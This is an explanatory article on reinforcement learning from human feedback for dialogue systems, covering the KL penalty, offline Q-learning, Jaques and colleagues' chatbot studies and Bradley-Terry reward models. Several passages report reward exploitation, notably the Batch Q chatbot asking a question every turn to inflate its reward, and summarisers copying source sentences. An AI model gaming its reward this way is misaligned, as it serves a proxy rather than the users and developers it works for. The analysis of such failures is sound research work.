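# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for dialogue systems: methods, reward models and the KL penalty

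## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback in a dialogue system?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgements or reactions as the measure of success. In a dialogue system, a program that converses with people in ordinary language, developers turn what people think of its replies into a number, called the reward, and then adjust the program so that its replies receive higher rewards. The method became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said in the announcement that it had trained the model with RLHF.

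A modern dialogue system is built around a language model, a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After its first training on web text, such a model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling act and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained further with RLHF and related methods, answered in two sentences and stopped.

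The usual method has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the language model to imitate example replies, so that it learns to answer prompts. People then judge the model's replies, usually by picking the better of two, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates replies to a large set of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then shifts the language model towards replies that score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Lambert traces this form of the method to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model.

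### A conversation as a series of decisions

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning comes from control problems and games. An agent in some state takes an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A language model is already a policy in this sense, where the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next token. The chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, so they chose among 20,000 actions at every step.

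Suppose a user writes "I failed my driving test today." That message is the first state. The policy assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and the system samples one, say "Sorry". The state is now the user's message plus "Sorry", and the system samples again, until the reply reads "Sorry to hear that. What went wrong?" The reward comes only once the reply is complete. A rater or a reward model can score the reply as it stands, or the system can wait for the user's response and compute the reward from that, as Jaques and colleagues did. If she writes back that she stalled twice, with thanks and a "haha", the thanks and the laughter may count as reward, and the system adds her message to the conversation to form the next state.

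Accounts of current training often treat the whole reply as one action. Lambert explains that in standard RLHF the prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the reply does not affect the next prompt, so each episode is one prompt and one reply. This makes the mathematics much simpler, but it also means that the reward does not reflect what the user might say next unless the raters considered it.

Because the system draws tokens at random, the same message can lead to different replies, and the aim of training is to raise the average, or expected reward. Keep the driving test and allow only two replies, the sympathetic one, worth 1, and a curt "OK.", worth 0. A policy that gives each a probability of one half has an expected reward of 0.5. A policy that gives the sympathetic reply a probability of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.9. Where rewards arrive at several points in a conversation, the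 objective adds them up:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over the conversations that policy π would produce. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. For single replies, developers usually set γ to 1, which means no discounting.

Training also has to share out credit among the choices inside a reply. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there on. If "Sorry" nearly always opens the sympathetic reply, its Q-value is close to 1, even though the token earns nothing when the system draws it. One family of algorithms, Q-learning, estimates these values and picks the action with the highest. It relies on a recursion:

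Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. Applying this rule repeatedly carries a reward at the end of a conversation back to the early choices that led to it.

Policy gradient methods adjust token probabilities directly. The system samples a batch of replies, scores each one and compares the score with a baseline, such as the batch average. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in a reply that scored above the baseline and lowers it if the reply scored below, with larger changes for larger gaps. Then the system samples again from the updated policy. Nobody has to identify which tokens made a reply good, because over many samples, tokens that appear mostly in good replies become more likely, while the changes roughly cancel out for tokens that appear in good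 and bad replies alike. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train the best-known assistants of 2022, is a policy gradient method.

### Fresh replies or recorded ones

Sampling again after each update makes this on-policy training, which means learning from replies that the current policy has just generated. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded interactions, which another policy may have produced, and cannot try anything new. Offline training is attractive for dialogue because conversations with people are slow and expensive to collect, and on-policy training with live users exposes them to a changing, untested chatbot. Recorded conversations can also be reused. Jaques and colleagues, for example, could design a new reward later and compute it from old conversations.

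Learning from a fixed log of conversations is difficult because of distributional shift, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) counts among the central challenges of the field. Training moves the policy towards replies that the log seldom or never contains. Q-learning is especially vulnerable because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates, and so favours whichever reply it has overrated the most. An agent still in conversation with people would try that reply, get a poor reaction and correct the estimate, but an agent limited to the log can't test it.

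The three-stage recipe avoids part of this problem. The set of human judgements is usually fixed, but the reward model can score replies that no person has seen, so the policy can keep generating new ones. Those scores may not be reliable.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Either way, developers need a measure of how far training has carried the policy from its starting point. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

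KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · [ log q(x) − log p(x) ]

In RLHF, q is the policy and p is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. The sum runs over every possible outcome x. The term in brackets is the logarithm of how many times more likely x is under the policy than under the reference model, and it is weighted by q(x), the probability that the policy produces x. If the logarithm is natural, the result is in nats.

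Take the two replies to the driving test again. Let the reference model give each a probability of 0.5, and let training move the policy to 0.9 for the sympathetic reply and 0.1 for the curt one. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The KL divergence would be zero if the policy had not changed, and ln 2, or about 0.693, if it gave the sympathetic reply every time. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in the original example gives 0.511. The divergence rises steeply when the policy adopts a reply that the reference model would hardly ever produce. If the probability of a reply goes from one in a thousand to certainty, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

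The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The software can therefore calculate the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log probabilities for each token, then add up the differences. Most methods multiply this total by the KL coefficient, β, and subtract the result, called the KL penalty, from the reward. The penalty discourages the policy from getting high rewards with text that the reference model would be unlikely to write.

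### Why imitation seemed insufficient

A simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback is to collect good conversations and train the model to imitate them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) argues that imitation alone is not enough. Chatbots of the time learned to predict the next line of dialogue, in this case from about 80 million pairs of turns in a collection of subtitles. Such models drifted towards "I don't know", which is a safe prediction because it is common in the data and fits almost any question, but it leaves the other person with nothing to say. When two of these chatbots talked to each other, they could get stuck in a loop, in one case repeating "See you later" to each other. Training by imitation scores each line against what somebody once said, without taking into account where the conversation goes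 next.

Those were small networks by later standards, and people made the argument again in another form after ChatGPT. Lambert recalls that in 2023 many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase (instruction tuning is another name for supervised fine-tuning). The doubters had some evidence, since a few thousand good examples can substantially change a model's manner and raise its scores on a narrow set of tests. Lambert answers that these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, and that RLHF generalises better across domains. He adds that imitation pushes the model towards one particular text, token by token, whereas feedback applies to the whole response and covers the kinds of response to avoid as well as the kinds to give.

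### Dialogue reinforcement learning before 2019

Researchers first applied reinforcement learning mainly to task-oriented dialogue systems, which help a caller do one thing and have few actions to choose from. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, describe NJFun, a telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey. They wrote all the prompts by hand and left the system to learn whether to ask a broad or a narrow question, and whether to confirm the speech recogniser's output with the caller. They reduced the conversation to 62 states, 42 of which offered a choice of two actions, which still allows 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, policies.

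To gather data, the researchers had NJFun choose actions at random in 311 calls in which AT&T employees carried out set tasks. At the end of each call, the system received a reward of 1 if its database query matched the task exactly and −1 if it did not. The researchers used the records to estimate how often each action led to each next state, calculated the Q-values and installed the policy that chose the action with the highest Q-value. In 124 test calls, task completion rose from 52% to 64%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The gains appeared in task completion, which the researchers had rewarded, and in closely related measures, but the callers' own ratings of the service did not change significantly.

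Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, based the reward on users' reports of whether a dialogue had succeeded. Their system, a telephone guide to restaurants in Cambridge, had only 20 actions. It earned 20 points for a successful dialogue and lost one point for each turn. Paid testers proved forgetful and inconsistent, so Su and colleagues used the feedback to train a reward model that predicted success from the course of the dialogue and allowed for noise in the ratings. The system asked the user only when the model's prediction was uncertain. Over three training runs and 2,550 dialogues, it asked 454 times. Late in training, users reported success in 90.9% of dialogues, against 87.1% for a system that asked every time and treated every rating as correct.

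For open-ended conversation, which has no task to complete, researchers wrote the reward by hand. Li and colleagues used a weighted sum of three measures. The first (weight 0.25) rewarded turns that were unlikely to draw any of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea". The second (0.25) penalised a speaker for repeating the meaning of its own previous turn. The third (0.5) rewarded coherence, meaning that the reply and the preceding turns were each probable given the other. Two simulated agents then conversed for up to five turns at a time, and a policy gradient method raised the expected total reward.

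Human judges preferred the resulting conversations to a baseline chatbot's in 72% of comparisons and preferred the baseline's in 12%. For single replies, the split was only 40% to 36%. The benefit therefore came over the course of a conversation, as intended, but the judges read exchanges between two chatbots, and the study did not test conversations with a person. The agents could also still get stuck in loops, asking each other's name and age in turn, because the penalty for repetition covered only a speaker's consecutive turns. Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward could not cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that ideally the system would get its rewards from people.

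A practical way of doing that came from work on Atari games and simulated robots, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted these choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted reward. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. Backflips suited the method because anyone can recognise one, while demonstrating one through a robot's joints or writing a formula for it is much harder.

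The timing of the feedback mattered too. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected simulated judgements only at the start of training, and the reward function captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally over and over. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent is learning.

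## How did the 2019 chatbots learn from users' reactions?

The telephone systems of the 2010s could check whether a caller had got what they wanted, but open-ended chat has no task to complete. Jaques and colleagues argued in 2019 that asking people to rate replies by hand does not scale. They proposed computing the reward from the conversation itself, mostly from what users typed next. Laughter or a pleased tone, for example, counted as feedback even if the user didn't intend it that way.

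They called the method Way Off-Policy learning and reported on it in a 2019 preprint and a published version, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020). The published version used more data, a different reward and a new set of raters, so the two sets of results need to be kept separate.

For both studies, the team trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, put them on a website and recorded what people said to them. This gave 14,232 exchanges in 2019, each a user's message and a chatbot's reply, and 46,061 by 2020. The researchers kept 45,179 of the 2020 exchanges after removing profanity, one-character messages and invalid input. They then trained new chatbots offline, using only the recordings, and cited a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 as a warning of what people can teach a system that learns from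 them live. The models were small recurrent networks. The main one in 2020 had 76.6 million parameters, and reinforcement learning took about half an hour on a single graphics card.

### Turning a conversation into a reward

The 2019 reward was a weighted sum of seven measures:

r = 0.16 · questions + 0.15 · laughter + 0.15 · words elicited + 0.14 · sentiment + 0.14 · sentiment change + 0.14 · similarity + 0.12 · conversation length

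To measure sentiment, the researchers used an existing network that predicts which of 64 emojis would suit a message, and gave each emoji a positive or negative weight. The sentiment change measure rewarded conversations in which the user's happiest moment came after the unhappiest one. The laughter measure counted how many times "ha" appeared in the user's message, and the "words elicited" measure was the length of that message. The similarity measure compared the meaning of the user's message with that of the reply, to keep the chatbot on topic. The question measure depended only on the chatbot, which earned half a point for a question word such as "what" and another half for a question mark.

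Jaques and colleagues had chosen these measures largely based on research into human conversation. Users could vote individual replies up or down with buttons on the website, and in 2020 the team compared the averages of 30 candidate measures for replies with upvotes, downvotes and no clear vote either way. Only some measures were higher for the replies people liked, and conversation length, which had been part of the 2019 reward, was not one of them.

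The 2020 reward used eight measures that passed. User sentiment and user laughter each had a weight of 0.10, and two measures of similarity between the user's message and the reply each had 0.15. The other half of the weight went to measures of the chatbot's own text: asking questions and positive sentiment (0.10 each), and avoiding repetition within a reply and across the conversation (0.15 each).

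The change affects what the experiment can show about implicit feedback, because the share of the weight on things the user did fell from about 70% in 2019 to 20% in 2020. A chatbot could raise most of the rest of the 2020 reward by itself, for instance by echoing the user's words. Much of that reward was therefore closer to the hand-written rewards of Li and colleagues than to a measure of users' reactions.

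### Why Q-learning overrates what it has not seen

The team started with Q-learning, which tends to overestimate values in offline training because it takes the highest of many uncertain estimates. Suppose every possible next token is really worth 0.5, and each estimate is 0.3 too high or too low with equal probability, so the estimates are right on average. With two tokens to choose from, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the larger of the two averages 0.65. These chatbots chose from 20,000 tokens, and with just ten the highest estimate is almost always 0.8.

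The recursion then copies the inflated estimate into the value of the preceding token, and so on back through the reply. The errors can be worst for tokens that never appear in a given context in the recordings, because no data correct those estimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. To reduce it, their batch-constrained Q-learning trains a model of which actions are likely in the data and lets the policy choose only among actions that model proposes. Jaques and colleagues adapted this method to dialogue, using a pretrained language model to propose the tokens, and compared the adaptation, which they called DBCQ, with their own method.

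### How Way Off-Policy learning keeps the estimates down

Part of the method was to make the estimates of future reward pessimistic. The researchers ran the network that produces these estimates five times with dropout and kept the lowest result. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, so several passes over the same input give slightly different outputs. If the five passes give between 0.58 and 0.62 for a familiar token, taking the minimum barely changes the estimate. If they range from 0.1 to 1.4 for an unfamiliar one, the estimate falls to 0.1. An established alternative takes the minimum over separately trained networks, but that needs more memory and computing, and it is not obvious how to make the networks independent when they all start from the same pretrained model.

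The larger change was to the objective. Instead of the expected reward alone, the algorithm maximises

L(q) = E[ r(τ) ] / c − KL(q ‖ p)

Here τ is a sequence of tokens, and q and p are again the policy and the reference model, which the researchers call the prior. The constant c, which they set to 2, balances the two parts. Multiplying the objective by c gives the penalised reward of the previous section, with c as the KL coefficient β. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) had already used this objective to tune generators of melodies and molecules.

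Since the penalty is a sum over tokens, each choice of a token a in state s contributes

r(s, a) / c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

where π is the policy. Suppose the reference model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.2 as the first word of a reply, and training has raised this to 0.5. The log-prior term, log p, is −1.61. The last term is +0.69, so the token costs 0.92 in total. If the reference model had given the token one chance in 10,000, the log-prior term would be −9.21, and only a very large reward could make up for it. This term steers the policy towards words that a fluent speaker might use, which are also the words most likely to appear in the recordings, where the value estimates have some basis.

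The term −log π, averaged over the policy's choices, equals the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. With the log-prior term alone, the best policy would always pick the highest-scoring token. The entropy term rewards the policy for spreading probability across several good tokens, which matters because chatbots tend to collapse into a few dull replies.

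The last component, Ψ-learning (Ψ is the Greek letter psi), changes how the algorithm looks ahead. It replaces the Q-value with

Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a) / c + log p(a | s) + γ · log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

and the policy chooses each token with a probability proportional to exp Ψ(s, a). The sum runs over every possible next token a′, where Q-learning would take only the maximum. Since Ψ already contains log p, each next token counts in proportion to its probability under the reference model.

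For example, suppose the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001. Before log p is added, the common token's value is correctly estimated at 1, while the rare token's is overestimated at 3. Ordinary Q-learning would pass 3 back to the previous step. Ψ-learning passes back ln(0.999 · e¹ + 0.001 · e³), or about 1.006, so the error has almost no effect. Most of this protection comes from the log-prior term, since a maximum would also choose the common token once log p was added to the values. The researchers therefore tested both forms, KL-control Q with the maximum and KL-control Ψ with the sum.

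At the end of a reply, the algorithm adds the user's answer to the conversation and uses the estimated value of the first token of the chatbot's next reply, so credit can in principle pass from one turn to an earlier one. But the team set the discount factor to 0.5, which halves a reward's weight with each step into the future and leaves little incentive to plan ahead.

### How Batch Q exploited the question reward

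Questions had the largest weight in the 2019 reward, and they were the only part of it that a chatbot could produce without the user's help. The Batch Q baseline, which was ordinary Q-learning on the recordings without a KL penalty, learned to ask a question in every turn and to make every reply the maximum length of 30 tokens. When a user opened with "hey, what's up?", it replied "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". Its later replies were similar, and one included "where did you say to me?"

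Batch Q started from the same pretrained language model as the others but had no penalty for moving away from it. Jaques and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence rose quickly and kept rising during training. The KL-control chatbots stayed closer to ordinary English. Their replies became cheerful and polite, with many phrases like "i'm so happy that you're not alone", presumably because such language had drawn warm responses in the recordings. They were also the only models in the 2019 comparison that made users laugh, though very rarely.

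### What the raters thought

Paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk talked to each chatbot for at least three turns in 2019 and at least six in 2020. They then rated it on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The table shows the sum of the five average ratings with 95% confidence intervals. The sum can range from 5 to 35.

| Chatbot | 2019 study (14,232 exchanges, 90 raters) | 2020 study (45,179 exchanges, 80 raters) |
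|---|---|---|
| Language model before reinforcement learning | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| KL-control Ψ | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |
| KL-control Ψ, several models averaged as the prior | 14.44 ± 1.96 | not tested |
| KL-control Q | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |
| Batch Q with the dropout minimum | 11.07 ± 1.82 | 9.38 ± 1.31 |
| DBCQ | 10.58 ± 1.55 | 10.17 ± 1.29 |

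Among the chatbots trained with reinforcement learning, those with a KL penalty did best in both studies, and as a group they were significantly better than the rest (p < 0.05 in 2019 and p < 0.005 in 2020). The benefit of the other components is less clear. The dropout minimum on its own lowered the total in one study and raised it in the other, but both differences were well within the margin of error. Ψ-learning did better than the version with the maximum in 2019 but worse in 2020.

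DBCQ's low scores are weak evidence against batch-constrained learning in general. The original method includes a component that slightly adjusts the proposed actions, which Jaques and colleagues had to leave out because tokens cannot be adjusted by degrees. They thought this omission might have been critical. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a discrete version of the method beat all the earlier algorithms in the comparison on several Atari games, which have far fewer possible actions than a chatbot has tokens to choose from.

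In 2020, raters preferred the chatbot as it was before it learned from anyone's reactions. The language model with no reinforcement learning (top row of the table) scored 16.03 and the best tuned model in the comparison scored 12.18, with intervals that do not overlap. Raters had also preferred the untuned model in 2019, but the preprint left it out of the tables and reported in a footnote that the quality ratings had not improved. The untuned model's 2019 score, 18.59, appeared a year later in the appendix to the published paper.

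Jaques and colleagues (2020) attribute the result to repetition. The gap was widest in diversity, where the untuned model scored 4.05 and KL-control Q 2.65, and counts of repeated words confirmed that the tuned models repeated themselves more. The researchers suggest that with so few recordings, the policy had narrowed its output to the kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in the data. This is plausible, especially as the tuned models repeated themselves more even though 30% of the reward's weight was meant to discourage repetition. More data might not have solved the problem. The second study had three times as many exchanges as the first, but the best tuned model trailed the untuned one by 3.9 points in both. This is not a clean test, because the base model, the reward and the raters had also changed.

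The reward itself may have been the larger problem, and the researchers accept that it did not cover everything that makes a conversation good. Training improved the combined measure of the users' reactions that they had chosen to count. KL-control Q and KL-control Ψ scored 0.10 and 0.25 on this measure (in standard deviations from the average), against −0.04 for the untuned model. Yet users gave the untuned model more favourable votes, with a score of 0.27, against 0.09 for KL-control Q and 0.04 for KL-control Ψ.

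The algorithm did better on a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, where it outperformed Batch Q, DBCQ, plain imitation and even the policy that had generated the data. But that problem has an exact reward and only two possible actions, so the result does not show whether the dialogue experiments needed more data or a better reward.

### Did reactions work better than votes?

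In both studies, Jaques and colleagues concluded that users' reactions were a better training signal than their votes. They tested this by training a separate chatbot on each measure alone, using the same algorithm for each. The 2019 results gave the claim some support. The chatbot trained on user sentiment scored 15.40 ± 1.49 and the one trained on votes scored 13.00 ± 1.65, though the intervals overlap slightly.

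In the 2020 results, the chatbot trained on votes and the one trained on user sentiment scored similarly, at 14.53 ± 1.96 and 14.40 ± 2.25. The authors emphasised the separate rating for quality, in which sentiment led by 2.60 to 2.53, but each figure has a margin of about 0.5. They also pointed out that training on votes had not produced a chatbot that received more upvotes. They attributed this to a lack of data, because users seldom pressed the buttons even though the instructions encouraged them to.

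The data support a weaker claim, that reactions did about as well as votes and required no effort from users. This comparison is not fully independent, because in 2020 the team had used votes to decide which reactions to reward. Among the chatbots trained on a single measure, the highest total, 15.48 ± 1.97, went to one trained to avoid repeating itself, which needs no user feedback. Every chatbot trained on a single measure in 2020 scored higher than KL-control Ψ, which used the same algorithm with all eight measures combined.

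Some reactions were also hard to produce on purpose. In 2019, users did not write their longest messages to the chatbot trained to elicit longer ones. The researchers thought that about 14,000 exchanges were too few for the chatbot to learn how.

### Learning from users by imitation

A later experiment suggests that reinforcement learning was not always the best way to use such data. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) adapted Ψ-learning to a game in which a model asks questions about a hidden picture. The model lost one point for each turn in which the picture could not yet be identified from the conversation, and two points whenever the other speaker answered yes or no. Ψ-learning scored −10.05, barely better than imitating all the recorded dialogues (−10.85). Imitating only a filtered selection of them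 scored −7.48, and the team's own offline method scored −5.57. The researchers also criticised Ψ-learning because it had to consult a separate language model throughout training, which adds complexity and another source of error.

Two teams had already tried in 2019 to train chatbots on users' feedback with supervised learning alone. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot". After each message from the user, a classifier estimated whether the person was satisfied with the conversation. If so, the message became a new example for the chatbot to imitate. If not, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the answer became training data for a second task, predicting the feedback that a user would give. In one conversation, the user asked about the chatbot's last mistake, and the chatbot talked about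 a toothpick business. When asked for a better answer, the user suggested that it could have "told me about a recent mistake".

The chatbot chose its replies from a fixed list, and the researchers measured how often it ranked the real next line first among 20 candidates in conversations between people. Adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised accuracy from 44.7% to 46.3% when the chatbot started with 131,000 human examples, and from 30.3% to 39.7% when it started with 20,000. The corrections it requested from users were especially useful, and 20,000 of them improved accuracy about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Corrections helped slightly more when the team retrained the chatbot halfway through collecting them, so that the later ones addressed the newer model's mistakes. These are modest gains on a prediction test, which did not measure whether users would have enjoyed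 the conversations more.

In the same study, Hancock and colleagues also trained the chatbot on its own replies, keeping only those after which the user seemed satisfied. Accuracy fell from 44.7% to 40.4%. They then trained a classifier to pick out the chatbot's best replies, but even with more than 34,000 examples it was not precise enough to help. Complaints tend to resemble one another ("what are you talking about?"), whereas the response to an excellent reply looks like ordinary conversation. If this holds more widely, user reactions are better for detecting failures than for ranking good replies, and a reward built from them will do little to help a chatbot improve from acceptable replies to good ones.

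Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, used explicit feedback instead. Their data came from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon's customers talked to chatbots built by university teams. Annotators read more than 15,000 of the conversations and marked, yes or no, whether each chatbot turn was comprehensible, on topic and interesting, and whether they would want to continue. A neural network, called the evaluator, learned to predict these four answers. Its four scores correlated at only 0.2 to 0.4 with people's overall ratings of 2,000 replies, but the researchers considered this enough to be useful, given how much people differ in judging conversation.

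They used the evaluator in two ways. One was to add its score to the training objective, so that the chatbot learned to imitate recorded replies and to please the evaluator at the same time:

loss = imitation loss − λ · evaluator score

with λ set to 10. To avoid reinforcement learning, they did not sample words and score the finished reply. They fed the evaluator a blend of all possible words at each position, weighted by the chatbot's probabilities, so that ordinary training could adjust those probabilities directly. The imitation loss had a role similar to that of the KL penalty, since it held the chatbot to plausible text while the other term pulled towards higher scores.

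The other method left the chatbot unchanged. It produced 15 candidate replies, and a second small network chose one using the evaluator's scores. Four annotators then rated 250 interactions on a five-point scale. The new training objective alone raised engagement only from 1.80 to 1.87 and coherence from 2.34 to 2.36. Choosing among candidates raised engagement to 2.16, and the two methods together reached 2.31 for engagement and 2.55 for coherence. Part of this gain may not come from the human judgements, because Yi and colleagues had trained the choosing network to favour replies that shared more wording with the one in the original conversation. Still, the evaluator could score replies that no annotator had read, whereas votes and laughter are available only for replies that users have seen.

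## How is a reward model built from human comparisons?

Yi and colleagues' evaluator was a reward model trained on yes-or-no answers about single turns. The reward models behind the assistants of 2022 instead learned from comparisons, in which a person reads two or more replies to the same message and says which is better.

### Why compare replies instead of scoring them?

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked contractors to rate text from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice between texts, but two good raters often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert the ratings before combining them. If most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless contractor could pass the quality checks by giving only those numbers. The ratings also drifted during training because raters adjusted to what the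 policy was currently producing.

People can compare two responses without sharing a rating scale. Christiano and colleagues found that people judging clips of robots and games sometimes had an easier time comparing clips than scoring them, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

A choice between two replies does not record how good either one is or how strong the preference is. Lambert points out that the chosen reply need not be correct or even good, only better than the alternative. Some developers ask annotators to rate the strength of their preference, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but they usually train the reward model only on which reply was preferred.

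### The Bradley-Terry loss

To turn choices into scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score r, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [ exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)) ] = σ(r_A − r_B)

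where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Nobody observes the scores, so a network has to learn them. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every token, with one that gives a single number at the end of the reply. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

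loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over all the comparisons. In the driving-test example, suppose the network gives "Sorry to hear that. What went wrong?" a score of 1.5 and "OK." a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the network predicts that 73% of people would choose the sympathetic reply. If the rater does choose it, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chooses "OK.", the gap is −1 and the loss is 1.31.

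| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

The loss function penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which keeps the network from making the gap between scores too wide. If 73 out of 100 raters choose the sympathetic reply, a gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58, while a gap of 3 gives 0.86 because the 27 dissenting choices add much more to the loss. The loss is lowest when the probability implied by the gap matches how often people prefer the reply.

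The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it, and the added amount can differ from prompt to prompt because raters only compare replies to the same prompt. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers usually fix a zero point after training. The size of the difference affects the predicted probabilities and the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

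### The template of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model trained on comparisons, PPO and a KL penalty. None of their four tasks was dialogue. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book in either a positive or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles.

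For each prompt, the model wrote four continuations and a contractor picked the best. Reading the prompt takes time, so choosing among four gets more out of each reading than choosing between two. The loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

loss = −ln [ exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)) ]

The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new, randomly initialized final layer, since judging text requires some understanding of language. The researchers trained it for only one pass through the human data, to avoid overfitting. They then rescaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the original model, so that scores stayed comparable each time they retrained it. They used PPO to train the policy on two million sampled continuations, with the score minus a KL penalty as the reward.

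The researchers collected the judgements in two ways. In the offline version, raters judged only text from the original language model, before any reinforcement learning. In the online version, raters kept judging samples from the policy as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. This was meant to keep the reward model accurate on the text the policy was now writing.

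The labels were noisy. When two of the researchers judged the same four samples, they picked the same one about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Contractors agreed with the researchers, and with one another, only 38% to 46% of the time.

Just 5,000 comparisons gave good results on the style tasks. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. They also preferred the sentiment model, by 77% to 23%, to one trained on the output of a product-review classifier, so the human comparisons captured something the classifier missed. Using 20,000 comparisons made little difference, and neither did collecting them while the model trained.

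Summarisation used up to 60,000 labels, and collecting them online seemed to help for this task. The table shows how often raters preferred the model trained online with 60,000 labels to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 96% | 91% |
| Model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
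| Model trained offline with 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

These figures are less precise than they look, because results vary between training runs. On Reddit posts, for example, the model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

### Why the summaries copied whole sentences

Raters preferred the model's summaries to human ones by a wide margin, yet slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries. These two results are hard to explain if the model had simply learned to write better summaries. Ziegler and colleagues found that it mostly copied, taking 98% of its sentences straight from the source on news articles and 71% on Reddit posts.

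Copying was partly a sensible response to the raters' instructions, which were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The original model sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so raters chose them, the reward model gave them high scores and the policy copied more. In a check by the researchers, 29 of the policy's 30 news summaries and 26 of its 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for the model trained by imitation. The policy also copied selectively. For instance, it rarely copied the opening of a Reddit post that began with "hi" or "hello".

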